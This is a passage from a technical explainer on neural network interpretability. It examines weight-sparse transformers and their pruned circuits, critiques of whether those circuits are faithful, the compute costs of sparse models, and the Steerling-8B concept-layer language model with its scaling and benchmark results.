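Each training step first updates all the weights as usual, including those that are currently zero. The method then keeps the same fraction of weights in every matrix, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return only if a single update makes it large enough to be kept. This may be one reason the method is inefficient at exploring different patterns of connections, a weakness that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

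The network starts with all its weights available, and the number allowed to be nonzero falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is still nonzero at the end. The researchers raise the learning rate as the network thins out. They also keep at least four nonzero weights in each neuron, because neurons with fewer tend to stop working.

The method also limits activations, usually keeping only the largest quarter at each point in the network. Some limiting helped, but stricter limits worsened the trade-off between performance and clarity.

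One part of the network stays dense, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. Without it, the few nonzero weights elsewhere would have to store which tokens often follow each other. The table is large but easy to interpret, since it only records how likely each pair is.

### Cutting out a circuit

Gao and colleagues find the circuit for one of their twenty Python tasks by training a mask over the network's nodes. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

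The mask has one adjustable number per node. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, the mask fixes the node at its average activation. Switching a node on or off is an abrupt change that gives no useful slope for training, so the method substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. Training minimises the task error plus a penalty for each node kept. A final search then finds the smallest number of nodes that reaches the target loss. The same mask applies to every prompt and every token, so the circuit has to work for the whole task.

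Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with similar loss on the training data. The sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges at any given task loss. Part of this difference comes from counting edges, because a dense network has 100 edges between ten channels and the ten neurons they feed, while a sparse one may have a dozen. The number of nodes could therefore differ by much less than a factor of 16.

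Keeping only the circuit showed that it is sufficient for the task, and deleting only the circuit showed that it is necessary. Neither test shows what the nodes do, so the researchers traced some of the circuits by hand.

### How the model closes a string

A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

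The first feed-forward layer uses two neurons for the preparation. A quote detector writes a positive number for either kind of opening quotation mark, and a quote classifier writes a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.

An attention head in a later layer then carries the result to the end of the string. An attention head computes a key and a value for each earlier token, and a query for the current one. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values. In this circuit the detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value. The query is nearly constant, so the head always attends to a quotation mark.

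Suppose the score is 6 for the opening mark and 0 for each of 20 other tokens. The softmax gives the mark a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or about 95%. If the mark's value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens' values are zero, the head outputs about 0.95 or −0.95. A positive output makes the double closing mark more likely, and a negative output the single one.

The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses nine. The other 32 presumably serve other purposes. On the full training data, some of the circuit's nodes still have exactly one meaning. For example, one node is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero everywhere else. Other nodes have less clear meanings.

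### A bracket counter that can be fooled

Another task is to decide whether a list of numbers should end with one closing square bracket or two. It needs two if it is nested inside another list. In the circuit for this task, some channels detect opening brackets. An attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far, giving a number that is larger for nested lists. A second head makes the model output two closing brackets if that number is above a threshold.

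An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets, so the circuit should make predictable mistakes. The figures below are illustrative and assume a threshold of 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit closes with | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Two |
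| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two | One |

Gao and colleagues found both kinds of mistake. The full network failed on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. These failures support the explanation more strongly than the circuit's small size does, because the explanation predicted behaviour that wasn't used to find it. They are weaker evidence that dense models count brackets in the same way, since other methods could also become less reliable as lists get longer.

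The three-step account is a simplification. Gao and colleagues removed redundant parts by hand and rescaled some nodes to compensate. The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the account leaves out another 59 units with 1,217 edges. The researchers thought this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

The researchers could only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. When the name appears again, a second head finds that place and copies the type from it.

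### Units that stayed polysemantic

In circuits for harder tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful even when connections are scarce, or that the networks may be too narrow. These networks have thousands of units per layer, while sparse autoencoders can have millions.

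Some nodes also carry information in the strength of their activation, so knowing when they are on does not fully explain them. In the bracket task, one node takes one value for text outside a list, another inside a list and a third inside a nested list. The researchers tested how common this is by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values. This generally impaired circuits less when the network had more nonzero weights. Removing more weights therefore made the circuits smaller but, by this measure, made the network harder to understand.

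### Whether the circuits are real

The mask is trained to select nodes that give a low error on the task, so the resulting circuit may use a mechanism that the full network does not. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found several signs of this in sparse models trained on simple stories. Drori first confirmed the main result on two of three language tasks, where the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, so the advantage does not appear only when counting edges. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

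Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. The nonsense task's larger circuit is somewhat reassuring, but there was no reason for the full network to contain a circuit for that task.

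Some nodes changed their meaning when the rest of the network was frozen. One node identified questions in the pruned model but not in the original.

A further test used sentences about two people, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first person. Drori pruned with examples in which the two people were of opposite sexes, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. On same-sex pairs, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits had learned the wrong rule and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-sex pairs.

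These experiments froze nodes at zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but that these would have had about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. The criticism concerns the pruning method, not sparse training itself. It weakens the 16-fold figure more than the account of bracket counting, whose predictions about the unpruned network were correct.

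It is also unclear whether sparse and dense models share circuits. Gao and colleagues hope that small sparse models will reveal patterns to look for in large dense ones. As early evidence, they found that the same tokens are hard to predict for both kinds of model, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starts. However, two networks can make similar mistakes even if their circuits differ.

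Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in simple logical proofs, then compared the circuits in a dense model and one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two circuits overlapped a lot when judged by each model's ten top-scoring attention heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random instead of by a fixed rule. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes barely more than by chance.

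### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit describes what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short rule could describe, across the whole range of training text, when a single weight matters. Their method does not need a pruned circuit, so Drori's objections do not apply to it.

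They set one weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. They gave these passages to Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, then removed it only where the rule applied.

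Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, which recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.008, which recovers 20%. The rule's score is the smaller of the first fraction (0.9) and one minus the second (0.8), so it is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The limit on tokens excludes rules that score well by applying to almost every token.

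The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The strictest test required a reliably high average score over ten samples of new text.

| Model | Weights that are zero | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | About 99% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | About 98% | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
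| Drori's dense model | None | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | None | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the best comparison because they have the same design and were trained on the same collection of stories. On the strictest test, the share of interpretable weights was more than six times as high in the sparse model as in the other. Using other language models to write the rules changed the percentages by up to 30 points but did not change the order of the four models.

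A dense model has far more nonzero weights, and each usually has a tiny effect, so any rule is hard to confirm. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences in how much each weight matters. Among the sparse models' most influential weights, about a quarter passed the strictest test.

Even so, about 85% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model failed the test. Some may have a clear purpose that a short rule about nearby tokens cannot express. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the rule could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use the preceding eight. A successful rule identifies when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight does in those cases.

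Individual weights also revealed structure inside neurons. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Several of these correspond to numbers of a particular length, such as one, two or three digits.

### The trade-off and what it costs

Removing more weights from a network of fixed size makes its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes its circuits smaller and its predictions better. The larger network has fewer connections per neuron, and it can store more information in the choice of which weights are nonzero. Specifying one position among a million takes about 20 bits, and one among a billion takes about 30.

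The extra size takes a lot of computation, because standard hardware does the multiplications for zero weights too. Longer training does not give the same benefit, since Gao and colleagues found that it lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. They also had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the network interpretable.

These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute, which corresponds to a loss roughly 30% to 50% higher at the same compute budget, according to the power law that Madsen and colleagues fitted to ordinary text. Leo Gao calls this inefficiency "terrible" and describes having to train a new model as a drawback that the team accepts to get clean circuits.

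Much of the problem is the hardware. Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Weights scattered among zeros do not form solid blocks, so the slower part of the chip has to process them. Gao and colleagues found that using the slower part is worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. Even then, computing the updates during training requires multiplying dense matrices.

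Special hardware would not close the gap completely, because a chip needs extra wiring to route each weight separately. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models cannot match the efficiency of dense ones and are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. But they expect improvements, for example from reviving the many neurons that die during training or from combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts.

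Better software has so far brought modest gains, far short of what closing a hundredfold gap would require. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that programs for handling irregular patterns of zeros speed up language models by up to 30% in use and 24% in training.

### Bridges to an existing dense model

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes two ways around the inefficiency of training sparse models. One is to train interpretable models more efficiently, and the other is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at extraction with what they call bridges.

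They train a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one with the same number of layers. A bridge before each attention and feed-forward layer connects the two models. Its encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and its decoder does the reverse.

Training uses three losses in addition to the usual one for predicting text. The first penalises inaccurate translations. The second penalises any difference from the dense model's own prediction when a computation starts in the dense model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the sparse model. The third does the same for computations that go from the sparse model to the dense one. Testing every possible mixture of sparse and dense layers would take too long, so each computation switches models only once.

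A researcher can then find a readable channel in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. Gao and colleagues did this with a channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and shifted its activations towards those for a single quotation mark. The probability that the model would close the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. They also changed a channel that marks lines starting with words such as "if" or "while", which should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker.

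Both examples used four-layer models and hand-picked channels, so they show only that some parts of the two models correspond. The method still requires training a sparse model. To save compute, the researchers suggest covering only a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or refusals.

### Cheaper ways to get sparse connections

Ordinary models may already be sparser than researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that feed-forward neurons in dense models describe circuits as compactly as sparse autoencoder features do.

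Other groups add sparsity to an already trained model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each weight matrix with the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. This creates a row of new units between the layer's inputs and outputs, each connected to only a few inputs and outputs. The paper does this for all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small, then adjusts the remaining weights with further training.

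| Method | Training text | Nonzero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition only | 4.2 million tokens | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| Decomposition and further training | 20.6 million tokens | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from scratch | 2,884 million tokens | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

The decomposed model matched the loss of a model trained sparse from the start, using less than 1% as much text, not counting the text used to train GPT-2. Its circuits were about as small on two of four tasks. On the other two, deleting each model's circuits damaged the decomposed model but did little or no damage to the one trained sparse from the start.

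In this comparison, about a third of the sparse model's weights are nonzero, compared with one in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' clearest models. Gao and colleagues had also found that moderate limits on activations help, but Yan and colleagues trained their sparse model without any. They also do not assume that each new unit has a single meaning.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, remove links between tokens but leave the weights dense. They add a switch to each link in a trained model's attention heads, then train the model to switch off as many links as possible while keeping the loss near a target. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges than in the original models.

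Draye and colleagues describe this as retaining the original loss, but their targets allowed it to rise slightly, from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo. By the same power law as before, offsetting the rise for OLMo would take about a third more training compute, which is small compared with a factor of 100. However, the method clarifies only where information moves and does not directly make the neurons in the feed-forward layers clearer.

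*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the active neurons instead of the weights. Each feed-forward layer of its five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active pass on a signal for each token. On a test like the one for MoE-X, where guessing would score 50%, a language model's descriptions of 100 neurons correctly predicted whether a passage would activate them 86.6% of the time. A dense model with the same loss scored 60.5% and one of the same width scored 66.7%, so most of the improvement comes from the limit on active neurons.

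The sparse model needs eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model to reach the same loss. Using 35 models with different widths and limits on active neurons, Korznikov and colleagues estimate that lowering the limit from 64 to eight requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss unchanged. That adds much less overhead than Gao and colleagues' method, but the estimate comes from very small models trained on very simple text.

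## Steerling-8B, a language model trained with a concept layer

Weight-sparse transformers are still small, and Sun and colleagues' bottlenecks gave a large language model at most fourteen labelled concepts. To get a larger model with far more labelled concepts, the company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, from scratch on 1.35 trillion tokens. It has a layer of 33,732 labelled concepts just before the output. The release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presented it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it writes to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data.

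In the full account that followed in August 2026, Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer reduces capability by a small, fixed amount, and that models with this layer become easier to understand as they grow. They dispute the common view that interpretability comes at the expense of capability.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model instead learns to fill in masks that hide a random share of the tokens in its training text. Steerling-8B writes one block at a time, starting with 64 masks and filling them in any order. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because training makes masks a familiar input, so they can measure how much a word in the prompt matters by comparing it with a mask.

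### Labelling more than a trillion tokens

Madsen and colleagues built a list of concepts with a system called Atlas, because no existing list covered the variety of text that language models train on. They sampled 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million short passages. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1, then gave each passage ten to fifteen tags in its own words, such as "missing dog". This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

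A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning. Mistral rated the coherence of each group, and the researchers discarded about 17,000 groups. Mistral then wrote a short name and a one-sentence description for each remaining group. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts, and the researchers added 126 labels for tone, demographic references and topics related to AI alignment. Science accounts for 38% of the concept library and medicine for 8%.

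To label the full training text, they trained a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict the concepts directly. It labelled 11 billion passages. The labelling took about 2% of the compute needed to train Steerling-8B, at the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token.

The labels are also rather loose. Mistral rated how clearly each concept was present in its passage on a scale of 1 to 5. Concepts derived from the original tags averaged 3.50, and those predicted by the small model averaged 2.94, just below the rating for "moderately present". Human raters scored small samples about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did. A typical training label therefore describes something that is in the passage but may not be central to it.

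Madsen and colleagues tested the concepts' names separately. For each of 100 concepts, they showed people only the words most characteristic of its passages. In 55% of responses, people said the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they called them incoherent. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written and less than 3 for the names of similar concepts. The names seem good, but the sample covers only one concept in a thousand.

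### An exact sum for every output score

Steerling-8B has 32 transformer layers. For each token, the last one produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model multiplies h by a list of weights W for each candidate token and adds up the products to get that token's score. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The known part, k, comes from the labelled concepts. Each has a direction, which is a fixed list of 4,096 numbers, and an activation between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. The model multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results to get k. It computes the unknown part, u, in the same way, using 101,196 unlabelled concepts that it develops during training. The remainder, ε, is what is left of h after subtracting k and u.

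The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits exactly too:

score = k·W + u·W + ε·W

Each concept contributes one term to the first or second part. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token, so a person can list every term.

Suppose the model is filling a gap in a passage about a fishing trip, and h has only two numbers, (3, 2). The weights are (1, 0.5) for "salmon" and (−0.5, 1) for "oven".

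| Part | Activation × direction | Share of h | Score for "salmon" | Score for "oven" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: river fishing | 0.8 × (1.5, 0) | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Known: cooking | 0.3 × (0, 2) | (0, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| One unknown concept | 0.5 × (3, 2) | (1.5, 1) | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Remainder | – | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | | (3, 2) | 4.0 | 0.5 |

The model gives "salmon" a probability e^3.5, or about 33, times that of "oven". Removing the fishing concept and leaving the other terms unchanged changes the scores to 2.8 and 1.1, which reduces the ratio to about 5.5. A reader can predict this effect from the table without running the model again.

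However, the three parts always add up to h, because the remainder is defined as h minus the other two. An ordinary transformer with the same weights and no concept layer would give "salmon" the same score of 4.0. The remainder therefore acts as a residual channel, like the one in Sun and colleagues' text-generating model. An edit to a concept works only if the remainder keeps its old value, because recalculating the remainder from h would cancel the edit exactly.

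The unknown concepts are a further complication because a person has to work out their meanings after training, much as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some with clear meanings, including British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters.

Tracing an output to training data is less exact than tracing it to concepts. Madsen and colleagues search an index of the training passages for those most similar to the model's internal representation of the output. They say the results show similarity, and they do not claim that these passages caused the output.

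### How training gives the concepts their meanings

The sum would be just as exact with random directions, so any meaning they have must come from training. Madsen and colleagues minimise the sum of four equally weighted losses, the first of which is the usual loss for predicting the hidden tokens.

The concept loss compares the known activations with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the method calculates the probability that the concept appears at least once among the passage's masked tokens:

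P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Here k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's activations at those tokens. With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.78. If the passage has the label, the loss falls as P approaches 1, and a single strong activation is enough to bring P close to 1.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever the labelled concepts leave out of h, which keeps the remainder small. The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts but, like concept whitening, misses nonlinear relationships. These two losses adjust only the unknown concepts, so the transformer itself learns from the other two losses.

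The pressure to predict text well could still cause concept leakage. To counter this, Madsen and colleagues replaced the model's own activations with the correct labels, always at first and half the time later in pretraining. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, phasing the labels out completely during pretraining did not affect capability, but it lowered the score for how well the concepts' directions matched their names from about 3.7 out of 5 to 2.6. Steerling-8B still had to learn to work without labels, since none are available when people use the model. The researchers therefore phased them out during mid-training, the stage after pretraining, and the directions still matched the names.

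### The parts that stay unreadable

The concept layer comes after all 32 transformer layers. In the fishing example, the table shows that the fishing concept made "salmon" more likely, but not how the model inferred from the text that fishing was relevant. The attention heads and neurons that computed this are as hard to read as those in any other transformer. Madsen and colleagues write that "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable", and they measure clarity only in the concept layer. Steerling-8B has one readable middle layer, the last, under the definition of a middle layer used for the other networks.

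The remainder is the other unreadable part. Madsen and colleagues tried removing it in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which forced every prediction to pass through the known and unknown concepts. The loss was higher throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half its advantage over chance. They kept the remainder because of this drop and because they did not know how it would change at larger scale.

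This is the only trial in which the concepts strictly limited the information reaching the output, and the model's loss of capability was large. The trial may overstate the loss that concepts cause in general, because the directions of this model's unknown concepts could span only 256 dimensions, which saves memory but restricts what they can express. But most of the concepts in the trial had no labels, so a model that used only labeled concepts would probably have done worse.

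### Does the cost stay fixed as models grow?

Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive and diffusion models with and without the concept layer to measure its effect at different scales. For each of the four families, they estimated the lowest loss at four compute budgets and fitted a power law. The table gives the exponent of compute and the estimated loss floor, with 90% intervals.

| Family | Exponent | Floor |
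|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The two models in each pair have different exponents, and the intervals do not overlap. The exponents would be the same if the concept layer raised the loss by a fixed percentage or the compute needed by a fixed factor. The "fixed offset" that Madsen and colleagues describe is a difference between exponents, so the gap in loss changes as compute grows. By these fits, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the concept model's loss relative to the ordinary model's by about 2% for autoregressive models and 4% for diffusion models.

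Taken literally, this means the concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones, which is better than a fixed penalty. If their loss were 10% higher at a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the diffusion models would catch up at about 10²¹ operations and the autoregressive ones at about 10²³. The estimated loss floors are also far lower for concept models than for ordinary ones. Those floor estimates cannot be right, since an ordinary transformer can compute the same scores as one with a concept layer that keeps its remainder.

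Madsen and colleagues do not take the steeper slopes literally either. They argue that the concept library, which is the same size in every model, burdens the smallest models most and so makes improvement with scale look faster than it is. Their formula for compute supports this, with the concept layer accounting for about two thirds of the operations per token in the 10-million-parameter model, 9% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3% in Steerling-8B. Making the transformer serve the concepts as well as the text may also hurt performance, and the slopes cannot separate that effect from the shrinking burden of the library.

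The rapid improvement among small models did not continue up to Steerling-8B. Extending the diffusion models' power law to its budget of 7.6 × 10²² operations predicts a loss of about 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72. A curve that levels off at a minimum loss predicts 2.61. This comparison tests how well small concept models predict a large one, so it cannot show how an ordinary model would have done with the same compute.

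The size of the gap at equal compute is also unclear. Madsen and colleagues plot the losses but don't tabulate them, and a scaling exponent gives only a line's slope, not its height. So we can't calculate from their published numbers how much extra compute would close the gap, or compare it with the factor of 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse transformers.

They describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list cover less than two. The ordinary models run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations and the concept models from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰. The two ranges overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰, at budgets hundreds of times smaller than Steerling-8B's. The diffusion exponents also depend on how one estimates the loss. For the ordinary diffusion models alone, four estimation methods gave exponents from −0.039 to −0.071, a wider spread than the difference the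 concept layer makes. The comparison is fair because each pair used the same method, but another method could change the size of the difference.

The study gives some reason to think the accuracy lost by adding the concept layer does not grow quickly with scale. It doesn't show that this loss stays constant, or how large it is for a model with billions of parameters.

### How clear the concepts are at 8 billion parameters

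Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B in three stages: pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, mid-training on another 150 billion with more mathematics and code, and instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer requests.

| Measure | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment with names, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
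| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

A concept contribution of 0.876 means the remainder makes up about 12% of the total size of the three parts of a score. In the fishing example, the contribution for "salmon" is almost the same, at (1.5 + 2.0)/4.0 = 0.875, but the named concepts supply only 1.5 of the 4 points. Madsen and colleagues do not publish the named concepts' share for Steerling-8B.

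The measure can also understate how much the remainder affects a score. If the known concepts add 10 to the score, the unknown ones subtract 8 and the remainder adds 2, the concepts' measured contribution is 18/20, or 90%. But the total is 4, and half of it comes from the remainder.

The alignment score of 3.77 falls between "partially" and "mostly" on a scale that rates how well the words a concept promotes match its name. Pretraining did not directly reward this match, so the score is decent evidence that the directions have the intended meanings. However, Mistral both wrote the names and judged the match, and a different judge would have made the test more independent.

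The concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because nearly every concept is absent from nearly every passage. In its own test, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each passage. A predictor that ignored the text and gave each of the 33,732 concepts a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022. Judging how well the model detects concepts requires knowing how often it finds those that are present.

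Among the small models, all four measures improved with compute, though individual models varied a lot. At a given budget, larger models separated known from unknown concepts better, while models trained on more text had directions that matched their names better. Steerling-8B scored slightly below the predictions from compute alone for contribution (0.876 against 0.915) and alignment (3.77 against 3.87). On independence, it scored 1.55, which was better than the 2.16 predicted from compute alone but much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a formula that treated model size and amount of text separately. The second formula fitted the small models more closely.

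### Known and unknown concepts became entangled

During pretraining, the independence loss stayed low for about two thirds of the run, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7, which meant the known and unknown concepts had begun to carry overlapping information. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to two training schedules, one that hid a growing share of tokens until the model had little text to work from, and one that made the model rely more on its own concept activations and less on the correct labels. Neither problem had appeared in the small trials.

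For mid-training, the developers chose the share of hidden tokens at random and added a second penalty for correlation between the known concepts and the remainder. The independence loss fell by 19%, from 1.907 to 1.546, but was still well above its level for most of pretraining. Instruction tuning then raised it to 2.863, higher than before mid-training. The developers are unsure why, but suggest that the concepts in an answer may differ more from those in the text before it than they would in an ordinary document.

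This weakens the claim that clarity improves with scale. Entanglement depended heavily on the training schedule, and after instruction tuning, someone who reads only the named part of a score may miss related information in the unnamed part. The contribution and alignment scores rose at the same time, so checking them would not have exposed the problem.

### Steering with the concept directions

If the concepts do what their names suggest, strengthening one should make the model write about it. Madsen and colleagues tested 72 random concepts by adding each one's direction to hidden states in the transformer's later layers. Mistral gave each continuation two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for writing quality. The last column of the table is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low.

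| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, steering produced text that expressed the concept slightly more strongly than prompting did, but the writing was much worse. About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, no matter how strongly the researchers steered.

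They therefore trained the model directly on steering during mid-training, injecting concept directions into the transformer and rewarding the model for activating the matching concept and producing its characteristic words. After this, steering worked about as well overall as prompting had on the earlier version. They do not report a prompting score for the improved model, which might also respond better to prompts.

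In a shorter trial, a run with this practice reached a higher harmonic mean than one without it (1.19 versus 1.09), with little change in accuracy on other tests. But because of this practice, the final steering results partly measure a skill that the researchers trained separately, so they are weaker evidence that the model relied on those concepts in its ordinary predictions.

### Comparison with other models

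Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B, before instruction tuning, with six open models of similar size on seven tests of common sense, knowledge and mathematics. The last column below excludes GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Average of seven tests | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
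| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |

The six models average 57.8, and Steerling-8B is about 11% below that. It beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, on which it scored 44.4 and they scored 13.1 and 17.4. Its GSM8K score was 14.0 before mid-training, which included 16 billion tokens of mathematics. Its lead over these two models therefore probably comes more from the choice of training text than from the efficiency of the design.

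Madsen and colleagues consider the result competitive because they estimate that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. They also say Steerling-8B is ahead of models with "comparable budgets", which can only refer to LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, so it is unclear how much less compute Steerling-8B used than those two.

The researchers took the other models' scores from published reports, so the testing methods may differ. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, OLMo 2 scored 79.8 and the other five scored between 45.9 and 53.2. Differences in how each group ran the test may explain part of that gap. The comparison also omits the two coding tests used to track Steerling-8B's progress. After mid-training, the model solved 8.5% of the problems on one and 11.0% on the other.

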